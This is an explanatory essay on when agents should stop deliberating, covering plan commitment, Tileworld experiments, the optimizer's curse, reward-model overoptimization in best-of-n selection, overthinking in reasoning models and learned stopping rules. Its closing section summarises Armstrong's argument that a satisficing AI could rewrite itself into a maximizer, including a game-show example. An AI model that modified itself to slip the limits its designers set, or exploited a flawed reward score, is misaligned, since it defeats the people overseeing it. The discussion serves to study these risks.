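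A driver who has decided to deliver north of the river this morning still has to choose a bridge and a first stop, but she doesn't have to think about jobs that would keep her on the south side. Bratman and colleagues build this into their agent as a filter, which drops new options that conflict with the current plan before the agent weighs their merits. An override lets a conflicting option through if it looks important enough on a quick check.

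Suppose the driver's override is a fee of €100, and three offers come in.

- **A parcel on her route for €15.** It doesn't conflict with her plan, so she considers it.
- **A parcel south of the river for €20.** It conflicts with her plan and pays less than €100, so she refuses without working out what it would do to her morning.
- **An urgent delivery south of the river for €300.** It conflicts too, but the fee triggers the override, so she stops to reconsider. She may still refuse if the late deliveries would lose her more than €300.

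The override replaces calculating the value of computation. Suppose working out how a conflicting job would affect the day takes €4 of her time. If the €20 job has a 5% chance of beating her plan, by €10 on average, thinking about it gains only 50 cents. If the €300 job has a 60% chance of beating it, by €150 on average, thinking gains €90. She can read the fee in a second, whereas making these estimates for every offer would require the work that the filter is supposed to save.

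If she sets the threshold too low, she wastes time on jobs she then refuses. If she sets it too high, she misses good ones. The second mistake is harder to notice because she never finds out what the jobs she filtered out were worth. She could check by going through a few of them after work, when she is less busy.

### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

*Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) presents a simulated robot and world, both with adjustable settings, for testing strategies like this. The robot moves around a grid, carrying tiles to holes and avoiding obstacles, and scores points for the holes it fills. Meanwhile, objects appear and disappear at a rate the researcher chooses. Pollack and Ringuette expected the best way of controlling the robot's reasoning to depend largely on the environment.

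In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) used a simplified Tileworld to compare bold agents, which finish a plan before reconsidering, with cautious agents, which reconsider after every step. They varied how fast the world changed and how long planning took.

Bold agents did better when planning was slow or the world changed slowly. When planning is slow, a cautious agent spends much of its time thinking while the holes disappear. When the world changes slowly, the old plan is usually still good, so checking it gains little. Cautious agents did better when the world changed fast and planning was quick. In those conditions, a bold agent can easily walk all the way to a hole that has already disappeared, or past a new one that is closer.

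Pollack's later experiments, reported in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, used a richer version of the world. The agent also had to refuel and stockpile tiles, and it scored more for filling a hole with tiles of the matching shape. She tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 runs of 80,000 time steps for each combination. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered before finishing a plan, while the least committed one stopped to weigh every change it noticed.

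The most committed agent scored higher at every rate of change, although the difference was never enormous, and at the slowest and fastest rates it could have been due to chance. In the slowest world, scores varied greatly from run to run because the agent sometimes completed every task. In the fastest, both agents failed at nearly everything, so commitment helped most at the rates in between. Pollack explains this by two effects that grow as the world speeds up. More options appear and there is less time to think about them, so filtering saves more. But the agent also completes a smaller share of the possible tasks, so missing a good one does more harm.

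These results seem to conflict with Kinny and Georgeff's, since Pollack found no rate of change at which the least committed agent did better. The richer world may explain the difference. Her agent had several kinds of goal to weigh up, so reconsidering probably took more effort, and Kinny and Georgeff's cautious agents had done better only when planning took little effort. Pollack also found that raising or lowering commitment beyond a certain point made no further difference, so a designer may not need to set the level of commitment precisely.

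Tileworld is artificial by design, so its best settings can't be assumed to suit a real robot. Pollack expects the same two effects to compete elsewhere, with the peak depending on the resources reasoning uses and the loss from a missed opportunity.

### Choosing when to reconsider

Many policies lie between boldness and caution, such as reconsidering at fixed intervals. Suppose it costs the delivery firm €2 to replan a van's route during the day. A road closure, cancellation or other change occurs every 20 minutes on average, and each one costs the firm another 5 cents a minute until it replans.

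| Time between replans | Cost of replanning per hour | Waste from outdated routes per hour | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | €12.00 | €0.75 | €12.75 |
| 20 minutes | €6.00 | €1.50 | €7.50 |
| 40 minutes | €3.00 | €3.00 | €6.00 |
| 80 minutes | €1.50 | €6.00 | €7.50 |
| 160 minutes | €0.75 | €12.00 | €12.75 |

The best interval is the square root of 2*c*/(*rw*), where *c* is the cost of replanning, *r* is the number of changes per minute and *w* is the waste per minute that each change adds. The firm should therefore replan twice as often if changes come four times as often, and half as often if replanning becomes four times as expensive. An interval twice or half as long as the best one raises the total cost of replanning and waste by only a quarter, so a rough estimate is good enough.

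The formula assumes that a new plan accounts for every change so far. But when the world changes faster than the agent can plan, the new plan is out of date by the time it is ready, and replanning more often may not help.

If the firm hears about each change as it happens, it can do better than a timer by replanning after every second change. Ignoring the first change wastes about €1 over the next 20 minutes, and replanning after the second costs €2, so the firm loses about €3 every 40 minutes, or €4.50 an hour. Replanning after every change would cost €2 every 20 minutes, or €6 an hour, which is no better than the timer. Waiting for the third change would lose €5 an hour. It can therefore be worth keeping a plan for a while after learning that it is no longer the best.

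An ideal agent would reconsider only when doing so would improve its plan enough to justify the effort. It can't know this without reconsidering, so it has to rely on signs that are easy to check, such as the driver's fee or the number of road closures. It can also decide, each time it makes a plan, how long to commit to it, as the robots in *Learning Robot Metareasoning* do.

Any such policy will sometimes make an agent stick to a plan that it would have dropped after a moment's thought. This looks irrational if each decision has to be the best one on its own, but sensible if designers judge a habit of reconsidering by its results over many occasions and then expect the agent to follow it, just as Russell and Subramanian judge a whole program and not its result on one evening. In a later paper on the stability of intentions, Bratman argues that this two-level test needs restrictions for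 people, who can reflect on their plans, but he conjectures that designers of artificial planners may be able to use it without them.

### Looking a little way ahead and taking one step

Some agents plan only a step or two at a time, so they have little to reconsider. In Richard Korf's real-time A*, published in 1990, the agent has to make its next move at a fixed time, so it looks a short way ahead, takes one step and then looks again. Elboher and colleagues, whose traveller left for the airport before completing a plan, trace the idea of acting before a search is complete at least as far back as Korf's work, but they let the agent choose when to act.

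Korf also developed a version called LRTA*, which learns as it moves. It keeps an estimate of the distance from each place to the goal. For each neighbouring place, it adds the distance there to that place's estimate, then moves to the neighbour with the lowest total. If this total is higher than the estimate for the place it is leaving, it raises that estimate to match.

Suppose a van at junction S has to reach a customer at G. There are roads from S to X, S to Y, Y to Z and Z to G, each 1 km long. The program starts with straight-line distances to G, which are 2 km from S, 1 km from X, 2 km from Y and 1 km from Z. X is across the river from the customer, and there is no bridge.

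1. **At S.** Going through X seems to take 1 + 1 = 2 km, and going through Y seems to take 1 + 2 = 3 km. The van drives to X.
2. **At X.** The only road leads back to S, for a total of 1 + 2 = 3 km. The program raises its estimate for X from 1 to 3, and the van drives back.
3. **At S again.** X now gives 1 + 3 = 4 km and Y still gives 3 km. The program raises its estimate for S to 3, and the van drives to Y, then Z, then G.

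The van covers 5 km instead of the shortest route's 3 km. If the program hadn't raised its estimate for X, the van would have driven back and forth between S and X forever. On its next trip from S, the van will go straight to Y. A program that looked two roads ahead would have avoided the detour the first time, because driving to X and back to S would seem to take 4 km in total, compared with 3 km through Y and Z.

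This method suits computer games. According to *On Backtracking in Real-time Heuristic Search* (2009), game companies limit the planning time for each action because a character has to respond quickly when the player sends it somewhere, however large the map is. LRTA* can meet such a limit because it plans only a few actions at a time, but the paths it finds can be poor.

The van could recover from its mistake because it could drive back from X. If the road to X had been one-way, it would have been stuck at the river. A program searching a map doesn't face this risk, because it can discard a bad route and try another. *Selection vs Control*, a post on LessWrong, distinguishes these two kinds of optimization. In selection, a program can try any option at any time, and only its final choice matters. In control, an agent follows a single path, and each step affects which options it has later.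 A chess program does both, since it searches through many possible moves but plays only one.

### How reversibility changes the value of waiting

Suppose an act has an equal chance of gaining 100 or losing 60. The agent can act now, or it can wait, losing 10 but learning what the result would be.

- **Act now and keep the result.** This is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 60 = 20 on average.
- **Wait, then act only if the result is good.** This is worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40.

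An agent that can't undo the act should therefore wait. But suppose acting also reveals the result, and the agent can undo a bad act in time to limit the total loss to 5. Acting now is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 5 = 47.5, which is better than waiting.

The agent always loses 10 by waiting, but it loses something by undoing the act only if the result is bad. It should therefore act first if the probability of a bad result, multiplied by the loss from undoing the act, is less than the loss from waiting. Here, it should act first if undoing the act would lose it less than 20. The gain doesn't affect this comparison, because the agent collects the 100 in the good case either way.

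The agent also has to discover a bad result early enough to avoid losing the full 60. If there is a probability *q* that it doesn't, acting now is worth 47.5 − 27.5*q*, and waiting becomes the better choice once *q* is above about 27%. A firm that tries a new route-planning program can see within a day that vans are arriving late, but it may take months to learn that customers are quietly leaving.

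Waiting can also be irreversible, because the opportunity might disappear while the agent waits. When the agent can't undo the act, a 40% chance of losing the opportunity lowers the value of waiting from 40 to 0.6 × 50 − 10 = 20, the same as acting at once.

These figures also show the most an agent should pay to make an act reversible, for example by buying a refundable ticket. If the agent could otherwise wait and find out, the right to undo the act for 5 is worth at most 7.5, the difference between 47.5 and 40. If it has to decide now, that right is worth up to 27.5.

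Elboher and colleagues point out that a reversible action can still rule out other plans, because doing it and undoing it both take time. Suppose the agent in the example also has a fallback worth 40, which it can take if it decides against the action. If the fallback stays available, acting first is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 35 = 67.5, and waiting is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 − 10 = 60. If the fallback expires while the agent is undoing its mistake, acting first is worth only 47.5, so the agent should wait.

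## Checking whether more analysis is making the choice worse

Analysis is wasted when it doesn't change the agent's choice. The months Cook's team spent on the Korean proof were wasted in this sense, because the tour stayed the same. Analysis that makes choices worse on average is harmful, even if the agent has no other use for the time. An agent can limit waste by considering what else it could do with each hour, but this doesn't prevent harm, which can begin with the first minute of analysis.

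According to Good's theorem, free information never lowers an ideal agent's expected result, so if more analysis does lower it, one of the theorem's assumptions must be false. Usually the agent trusts its evaluations too much.

### How flawed ratings lead to worse plans

Suppose a firm has a safe plan worth 10. It can also examine speculative plans, each really worth 5, at no cost. Its rating program independently rates each speculative plan 13 or −3 with equal probability, so the ratings are right on average.

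An agent that believes the ratings takes any plan rated 13. With one speculative plan, it gets 5 half the time and 10 otherwise, for an average of 7.5. With three, there is a 1/8 chance that none of them is rated 13, so the average falls to 1/8 × 10 + 7/8 × 5, or about 5.6.

| Speculative plans examined | Value the agent expects | Value it gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 11.5 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 12.25 | 6.25 |
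| 3 | 12.6 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 13.0 | 5.0 |

The agent estimates from its ratings that the first examination gained 1.5 and the next 0.75, when they actually lost 2.5 and 1.25. If it uses the same ratings to calculate the value of more computation, it will keep analysing, and it will detect the harm only when it compares its results with its expectations.

Rating the same plan again has the opposite effect. If the agent has one speculative plan and averages two independent ratings of it, it takes the plan only when both are 13, which happens a quarter of the time. Its average result rises from 7.5 to 8.75 with two ratings and to 9.7 with four. But this works only if the errors are independent. If the 13 comes from a mistake in the map, the program will produce another 13 every time.

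### Discounting the ratings

If an agent knows that every speculative plan is worth 5, it can ignore the ratings and keep the safe plan. In practice, plans differ in value and ratings carry some information, so the agent should move each rating part of the way towards the average.

Suppose the true values of speculative plans follow a bell curve around 5 with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 6, and the rating errors follow one around zero with a standard deviation of 8. The best estimate of a plan's value is then

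5 + *w* × (rating − 5), where *w* = 6² / (6² + 8²) = 0.36

A rating of 13 now means about 7.9, which is less than the safe plan's 10. A speculative plan is worth taking only if its rating is above 18.9.

| Speculative plans examined | Average result with raw ratings | With discounted ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 9.72 | 10.14 |
| 3 | 9.65 | 10.39 |

The same ratings that lowered the average result now raise it. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post on choosing between noisy estimates, gives a short proof that this holds in general. A correctly discounted rating is the plan's average true value given everything the agent has seen. So whatever ratings come up, the plan with the highest discounted rating is on average at least as good as the one with the highest raw rating.

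The proof assumes that the agent knows how much plans really vary. If it thought their standard deviation was 24 instead of 6, *w* would be 0.9, and the agent would expect a plan rated 13 to be worth 12.2, so it would take the bad plan again. A delivery firm can estimate *w* from its records. If plans that the program rated €100 better than average turned out €36 better, *w* is 0.36.

A firm without such records could use a method that needs no probabilities, described in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019). The firm sets a minimum value it must reach, then calculates each option's robustness by subtracting that minimum from the option's rating and dividing the result by the typical size of the rating's error. It picks the most robust option, which is the one whose rating could be most wrong, relative to its typical error, while the option still reaches the minimum.

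Suppose the safe plan's rating of 10 is typically off by 1 and the speculative plan's rating of 13 is typically off by 8. If the firm needs at least 8, the safe plan's robustness is 2 and the speculative plan's is about 0.6, so the firm should take the safe plan. If it needs at least 12, the safe plan falls short even if its rating is exactly right, so the speculative plan is the better choice. The method still relies on the firm's estimate of how large its errors are.

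### The optimizer's curse

In 2006, the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler used the term "optimizer's curse" for the disappointment that follows from choosing the option with the highest estimate. It affects an agent even if each estimate is right on average, because the highest estimate is more likely than the others to be an overestimate.

Ben-Haim gives a proof in two steps. Compare the chosen option with the one that is really best.

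1. The chosen option's true value is no higher than the best option's. Its estimate therefore exceeds its own true value by at least as much as it exceeds the best option's true value.
2. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the best option's estimate, or the agent would have chosen the best option. So the overestimate in step 1 is at least as large as the error in the best option's estimate.

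That last error is zero on average, so the average disappointment can't be negative. It is above zero whenever the agent has some chance of choosing wrongly.

In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and the estimates of their value have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so an agent that picks it expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. With ten options, the average disappointment grows to 1.54. In its basic form, the optimizer's curse causes this disappointment without making the choice worse, since every option here was worth the same.

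Disappointment shrinks when one option is clearly better. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives corrected figures for three options whose true values are equally spaced. The original figures understated the disappointment because of a simulation error.

| Distance between neighbouring options | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
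| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

At a distance of 1, the original paper had given the disappointment as 0.22, less than half the correct figure.

The curse does harm when some estimates are less reliable than others. If every rating is equally noisy and the plans are otherwise alike, discounting moves all the ratings towards the average but keeps them in the same order, so the agent makes the same choice. In the firm's case, the agent compared a safe plan that was certain to be worth 10 with the luckiest of several guesses. The curse also does harm when a manager sets a budget by the winning estimate, or cancels a sound project because a rough proposal looks better.

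Errors have a different effect when the options share them. If one mistake in the map raised or lowered all the speculative ratings together, they would all be 13 half the time and all −3 the other half. The agent would then get 7.5 on average whether it examined one plan or ten. Examining more plans would do no further harm, though it would not undo the harm from examining the first.

An agent can also use two independent sets of estimates, one to choose a plan and the other to predict how well it will do. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* shows that this prediction is right on average, because the errors that made the plan look best in the first set don't affect the second. Data scientists do this when they choose a model on one part of their data and measure its accuracy on another. Using separate sets removes the disappointment, but the agent gives up some of the information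 it could have used to choose.

### Game trees in which deeper search chose worse moves

Nau (1980) proved in *Pathology on Game Trees* that, for an infinite class of games, a program plays worse the further it looks ahead, as long as the search stops before the end of the game. Most researchers at the time believed that looking further ahead improved play.

The programs use a method called minimax. They look a fixed number of moves ahead, rate the positions they reach, and work backwards, assuming that each player picks their best move. Minimax treats the ratings as if they were correct.

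In the simplest of Nau's games, every position offers two moves. When the choice matters, one wins and the other loses. Suppose a program rates one position in ten wrongly. If it rates only the positions right after its own move and breaks ties at random, it picks the winning move 90% of the time.

Now suppose it also looks at the opponent's replies.

- **After the winning move,** both replies leave the program in a won position. The program recognizes the move as a win only if it rates both positions correctly, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.
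- **After the losing move,** one reply beats the program and the other lets it win. The program mistakes the move for a win if it rates both positions as won, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

The program rates the winning move above the other with probability 0.81 × 0.91, or about 0.74. About a quarter of the time it rates them equally and has to guess. Overall, it picks the winning move 86% of the time, compared with 90% when it looked less far ahead. That falls to 83% when it looks three moves ahead and 73% at five.

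Nau proved that as a program searches deeper, its chance of choosing a correct move eventually falls to that of random play, for almost every pattern of errors and all but a limited number of these game trees. Deeper search makes it more likely that all the moves receive the same value, which leaves the program no basis for choosing between them.

Chess and draughts don't seem to behave this way. Nau suspected that most games have the same tendency but that other factors usually outweigh it. His proof assumes that errors in neighbouring positions are independent, whereas in chess a position with an extra queen tends to stay good for several moves. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) found that the effect doesn't occur in a model that gives positions many different values, instead of just won and lost, and represents the rating errors appropriately. Deeper search therefore doesn't guarantee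 better moves, but it does harm only in unusual games.

### Selecting answers by a learned score

A common way to get a better answer from a language model is to generate several and keep the one with the highest score from a reward model, a second model trained to predict which answers people would prefer. The accuracy of those scores limits how well this works.

Suppose 30% of answers are good and score 0.9, and 69% are bad and score 0.2. The remaining 1% are also bad, but the reward model mistakenly scores them 1.0. The program picks a good answer if at least one answer is good and none scores 1.0. With *n* answers, the probability of this is 0.99ⁿ − 0.69ⁿ.

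| Answers generated | Chance that the chosen answer is good |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 4 | 73% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 100 | 37% |

More candidates help at first because most high scores are deserved. After about ten, extra candidates mainly give the program more chances to find an answer that scores higher than it deserves, and the winning score keeps rising.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller ones to imitate it, and selected answers by the smaller models' scores. As they selected harder, the large model's score first rose and then fell. For choosing the best of *n* answers, it roughly followed

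*d*(α − β*d*), where *d*² = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

Here α and β are constants for each reward model, and the best point is *d* = α/2β. Going from 10 answers to 1,000 only about doubles *d*. These models are small by today's standards, but the experiment showed that a program can search too hard even when extra candidates take no time or compute to produce.

Some learning programs have the same problem. Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error, updates its estimate for each action using the highest estimate among the actions that could follow, so overestimates spread to earlier actions. Hado van Hasselt's Double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates, using one to pick the next action and the other to value it.

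### Do reasoning models think themselves into mistakes?

Researchers use "overthinking" to mean both reasoning that only wastes tokens and reasoning that replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Many studies can't distinguish the two because they compare long reasoning on some questions with short reasoning on others.

Davidov, Cohen and colleagues note in *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) that wrong chains of reasoning tend to be longer than correct ones. But hard questions could cause both the length and the errors. De Sabbata and colleagues found that every method they tested produced more text on hard questions.

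To detect whether more reasoning is making answers worse, researchers have to vary the amount of reasoning on the same question. Comparing long answers with short ones can mislead, because the long ones may be answers to harder questions. Suppose a model writes 500 tokens on easy questions and gets 95% right, and writes 5,000 on hard ones and gets 40% right. Its long answers are less accurate, but if it were cut off at 500 tokens on the hard questions, it might get only 10% of them right.

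*The Danger of Overthinking*, a 2025 study of software agents by Alejandro Cuadron and colleagues, partly tests whether more analysis makes choices worse. They had a language model score 4,018 attempts to fix problems in real programs, with higher overthinking scores for agents that kept reasoning instead of trying things out. Attempts with higher scores succeeded less often, but this could be because harder bugs lead to both more reasoning and more failures. Picking the attempt with the lower score improved results by almost 30%. Comparing attempts at the same bug removes the difference in difficulty, but an agent may also deliberate more because it has already gone wrong.

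*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, by Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues (2025), provides stronger evidence of harm. The researchers gave models different reasoning budgets for the same questions, and on several tasks accuracy fell as the reasoning got longer. One task mentioned an apple, an orange and some irrelevant probabilities, then asked how many fruits the person had. With more reasoning, some models were more likely to use the probabilities in their answer. The researchers designed these tasks to mislead, so the results show that longer reasoning can reduce accuracy, but not how often it does so in ordinary use.

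### Where the answer first appears

In *Stop Spinning Wheels*, Wei, Pang and colleagues (2025) cut off models' reasoning at many points and made the models answer. Accuracy started low, rose unsteadily as the models reasoned for longer, then levelled off. They place the start of this plateau at the point where a model finishes its first complete line of reasoning and commits to a definite answer.

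They located this point by hand for Qwen3-32B, an open model. Stopping there would have used about 63% and 61% of the usual tokens on two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and 43% on GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions. The point varied a lot between questions, with no clear pattern.

Wei and colleagues found that when a model's first definite answer was wrong, further reasoning rarely corrected it. On one question, a model guessed "perhaps 24", then reconsidered 16 times and reached the same guess each time. In other cases, the model repeated a guess until it stated the guess as a firm conclusion.

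Some of the reasoning on the science questions was harmful. When the researchers checked the errors by hand, few came from the initial reasoning. Most arose when the model reconsidered a correct answer. The model also got stuck in a loop and never finished reasoning on about 1% of questions from the 2024 AIME and 7% from the 2025 AIME.

Wei and colleagues then built a rule for stopping the reasoning near the point they had identified. A reasoning model ends its reasoning with a special marker, and at every step it ranks all the tokens it might write next, including this marker. The rule stops the reasoning if the marker is among the five most likely tokens, or if it has ranked fairly high for several sentences in a row. The table shows accuracy with full reasoning and with the rule.

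| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.2% → 72.2% | 63.3% → 63.3% | 60.1% → 64.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 75.6% → 73.3% | 70.0% → 68.9% | 64.3% → 67.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 82.2% → 82.2% | 74.4% → 74.4% | 66.5% → 68.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.2% → 82.2% | 65.6% → 66.7% | 69.5% → 71.2% |

On the mathematics questions, accuracy barely changed, so most of the reasoning the rule removed had been wasted. On the science questions, all four models did better with about half the tokens, which suggests that the extra reasoning had been doing some harm. The gains are small, and the largest comes to only nine of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. The four models also answered the same questions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four separate tests would be.

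### Learned stopping rules compared

Several methods from 2026 use a model's internal state, the numbers it computes as it processes each token, to learn when it should stop analysing. They differ mainly in what they predict.

*DyCon* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates after each reasoning step how many more tokens a model will write, using a simple formula fitted to that model's runs on 600 practice problems. When the estimate is low, the method makes the model less likely to write words that begin another round of checking. On a model with seven billion parameters, it cut tokens by 16% to 39% on six sets of mathematics questions. Accuracy stayed the same or rose by up to 3.3 points, but the largest gain was on AIME 2024, where it amounts to a single question.

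The weakness of this target is that it includes work the model would do but should skip. If a model habitually checks a finished answer for another 3,000 tokens, the formula is trained to count those tokens as remaining work. It can therefore give the same estimate for wasted checking as for a difficult problem.

Davidov and colleagues estimate the probability that a model's final answer will be right. If it falls below a threshold, the model gives up and passes the question to a person or a stronger model. Like a house seller's reservation value, the threshold represents what the agent can get by stopping. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, they set the threshold so that the model gave up on 90% of questions. Qwen2.5 then got 91% of the remaining questions right, compared with 75% for the best alternative method, and Phi-3 got 64% right, compared with 34%.

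These figures cover only the 10% of questions that the models answered. Out of 1,000 questions, Phi-3 would answer 100 and get 64 right, whereas it would get about 160 right if it answered them all. The method is useful when someone else can take over the abandoned questions, or when a wrong answer is worse than none.

*Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) predicts when a model has settled on an action. During training, the researchers repeatedly cut the reasoning off and recorded the action the model would take. They counted the action as settled at a given point if it matched the final action there and at every later check. Once the action is predicted to have settled, the agent stops reasoning and measures the model's uncertainty about it. If the uncertainty is too high, the agent queries a larger model over the network.

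They compared this with agents that reasoned in full and then decided whether to ask. On programming, question answering and a simulated household robot, their agent did 43% to 65% less reasoning. To choose the two thresholds, they test many pairs on past tasks and keep only those that pass a statistical test for both performance and the number of calls to the larger model. If no pair passes, the agent reasons in full and never asks. The guarantee holds only if new tasks resemble the old ones.

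Their work also suggests that more analysis can do harm without changing the action. A model that keeps reasoning after it has settled on a poor action can become more confident in it, and then the agent no longer asks for help. The agent therefore has to measure its uncertainty before the extra reasoning hides it.

*When Should Agents Think?* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) predicts which turns of a long task need new reasoning. For example, an agent that has planned a purchase can often make the next few clicks without thinking again. The researchers removed the reasoning from one turn at a time in successful runs and checked how much less likely the model became to take the same actions on that turn and later ones. If the drop was small on all of these turns, they treated the reasoning as unnecessary and trained the model to skip it.

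Compared with ordinary training, this method reduced reasoning tokens by 32% on simulated science experiments, 46% on tasks in everyday apps, 62% on research questions and 80% on web shopping, with similar success rates. In the app tasks, a rival method, AdaptThink, succeeded more often (68.7% of the time, compared with 65.1%) but used about a quarter more tokens.

| Method | What it predicts | Reduction in reasoning or total tokens | Effect on results |
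|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Whether the model is about to stop | 16% to 57% | −2.2 to +4.6 points |
| Tu and colleagues | How much reasoning is left | 16% to 39% | 0 to +3.3 points |
| Farzaneh and Simeone | Whether the action has settled | 43% to 65% | Stayed above a set minimum |
| Cheng and colleagues | Whether a turn needs new reasoning | 32% to 80% | Similar success rates |

The reductions aren't directly comparable, because each study used different models, tasks and baselines. All these methods ran on small open models, so the reductions could differ for the largest ones.

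### Signs that the agent is stopping too early

A rule that saves tokens can also cut off useful reasoning. The clearest sign is a fall in accuracy on the same questions. When Wei and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a fixed budget on AIME 2024, its accuracy fell from 72% to 59%. Their own rule kept it at 72% with slightly fewer tokens, so the fixed budget was stopping the model early on questions that needed more reasoning. Skipping the reasoning altogether caused a larger drop in Tu and colleagues' tests, where a model's score on the same competition fell from 50% to 17%.

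A model stopped before it finishes reasoning may also write a longer answer. When Wei and colleagues stopped Qwen3-32B after 1,000 tokens of reasoning, it wrote an answer of 5,803 tokens. When they stopped it after 2,000, the answer was 3,563 tokens. The shorter limit therefore made the whole response longer, while accuracy was 57% both times. Anyone measuring how many tokens a stopping rule saves should count the answer as well as the reasoning.

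Frequent requests for help can be another sign that an agent is stopping its analysis too early. Farzaneh and Simeone point out that cutting reasoning short can leave a model less confident than it should be, so it asks for help with decisions it could have made itself.

Labels from a judge are less reliable. Mia and Amini (2026), in *Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink*, had GPT-4.1 sort agents' attempts by whether they contained too much reasoning, too little or enough. Every attempt labelled "too little" ended in a wrong or incomplete answer. But the researchers had capped each response at 4,096 tokens. On 165 research tasks, the model Phi-4-reasoning reached the cap 164 times, and the judge labelled 103 of its attempts "too little". At least 102 of those had therefore reached the cap, so their labels may reflect the cap rather than the model's own decision to stop.

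A model can also stop too early when an attempt looks bad but might recover. Suppose it has a 25% chance of getting a question right, and giving up is worth as much as a 30% chance. Under Davidov and colleagues' rule, the model would give up. But another page of reasoning might raise the chance to 85% a quarter of the time and lower it to 5% otherwise. If the model wrote that page and gave up only in the bad case, the result would be worth 0.25 × 0.85 + 0.75 × 0.30, or about 0.44. That is about 0.14 more than giving up immediately, so the model should write the page if doing so uses up less than that. Davidov and colleagues show that their rule is always at least as good as finishing every answer, but that a rule that waits until a fixed point can beat it when attempts recover like this.

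To find out whether extra reasoning helps, wastes time or does harm, a designer can compare the model's answer at the proposed stopping point with its answer after further reasoning, the same kind of check as the delivery firm's overnight runs. Suppose that in 200 trials the answer stays the same 183 times, changes from wrong to right 5 times and changes from right to wrong 12 times. The extra reasoning was wasted in most trials and seems to have done more harm than good in the rest. But if the two kinds of change were equally likely, 12 or more of the 17 changes would still be from right to wrong about 7% of the time. The designer can already stop earlier to save tokens, but needs more trials before concluding that the extra reasoning makes the answers worse.

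## Predicting what an agent that stops early will do

People who have to judge an agent often can't watch its search. Suppose a town council wants to know whether the delivery firm's van will pass the primary school tomorrow. The council has the firm's map and list of stops, but not its software. Three routes are nearly equal in length. The north route is 41.0 km, the centre route 41.2 km and the south route 41.3 km. Only the centre route passes the school.

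The council can predict the van's route from the map if the firm uses a maximizer. The north route is the shortest, so the maximizer must choose it, whatever method it uses. If the firm instead uses a heuristic search that stops early, the map isn't enough, because the search may end with whichever of the three routes is easiest to reach from its starting point. With a different starting route or time limit, the van might pass the school.

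The commenter who separated maximizers from optimizers in the 2015 LessWrong thread said they could work out what properties the best solution has, and that few solutions have them, but that it would be much harder to predict what an overnight tabu search will return. For example, if vans could travel in straight lines, the shortest round trip would never cross its own path, because uncrossing two legs always shortens the trip. An observer therefore knows that the best tour of 80,000 places has no crossings without calculating the tour, but a search that stops early may leave some in.

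The same commenter admitted that this might be a matter of perspective. Anyone can run tabu search many times and look at the results, but the best solutions may be impossible to find. If the council borrowed the program, ran it 300 times from random starting routes and never saw the centre route, it could be about 95% confident that the chance of getting that route was below 1%. It would need about 30,000 runs without seeing the route to be equally confident that the chance was below one in 10,000. The results would apply only to that program, with that time limit, on a computer of that speed.

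Predictions about the maximizer can also fail. If roadworks add 300 metres to the north route, the centre route becomes the shortest, and a council using last week's map will predict the wrong route.

It is often easier to predict how well an agent will do than what it will do. Someone playing against a strong chess program can be almost certain of losing without knowing the program's next move. The council can likewise predict the length of the van's route to within 1% without knowing which of the three routes it will take, since all three are about equally long. Not knowing the route matters because the routes differ in whether they pass the school, which the firm doesn't take into account.

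### Whether a satisficer would become a maximizer

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong argued against the idea that an agent that settles for good enough is safer than one that always wants more. His satisficer needs a minimum level of expected utility. If it values every paperclip equally and needs an expected nine, it will be satisfied once it is 90% sure that it has made ten.

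Armstrong pointed out that an agent that can rewrite itself can easily reach such a target by becoming a maximizer. A maximizer always takes the action with the highest expected utility, so it should do at least as well as a satisficer in the same position. If the satisficer's own plan is complicated and rewriting itself is simple, rewriting is the easier option. Armstrong concluded that, without very good rules against this, people should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers.

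A commenter described a case in which a satisficer can succeed only by rewriting itself as a maximizer. Sally, a satisficer who needs an expected nine paperclips, is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she can take nine, or refuse them and get ten. As a satisficer she would take the nine, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. She therefore rewrites herself as a maximizer, who would hold out for ten, and this raises her expected total to nine.

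Another commenter replied that Sally could avoid this by choosing a whole strategy before the toss and sticking to it. She would then refuse the nine paperclips without becoming a maximizer in general. When several strategies met her target, she could still choose among them by whatever rule she had used before.

Another objection was that Armstrong had built the maximizer into the satisficer by giving the agent a utility that rises with every paperclip, then adding a rule that it should be content with nine. Such an agent will treat the rule as an obstacle. If its utility instead rose until nine paperclips and then stayed level, it would be indifferent between nine and ten, and would have no reason to rewrite itself. Armstrong replied that this second agent is already a maximizer, with a limit on its utility. He thought the remaining disagreement was about words, since the first kind of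 satisficer tends to become a maximizer anyway.

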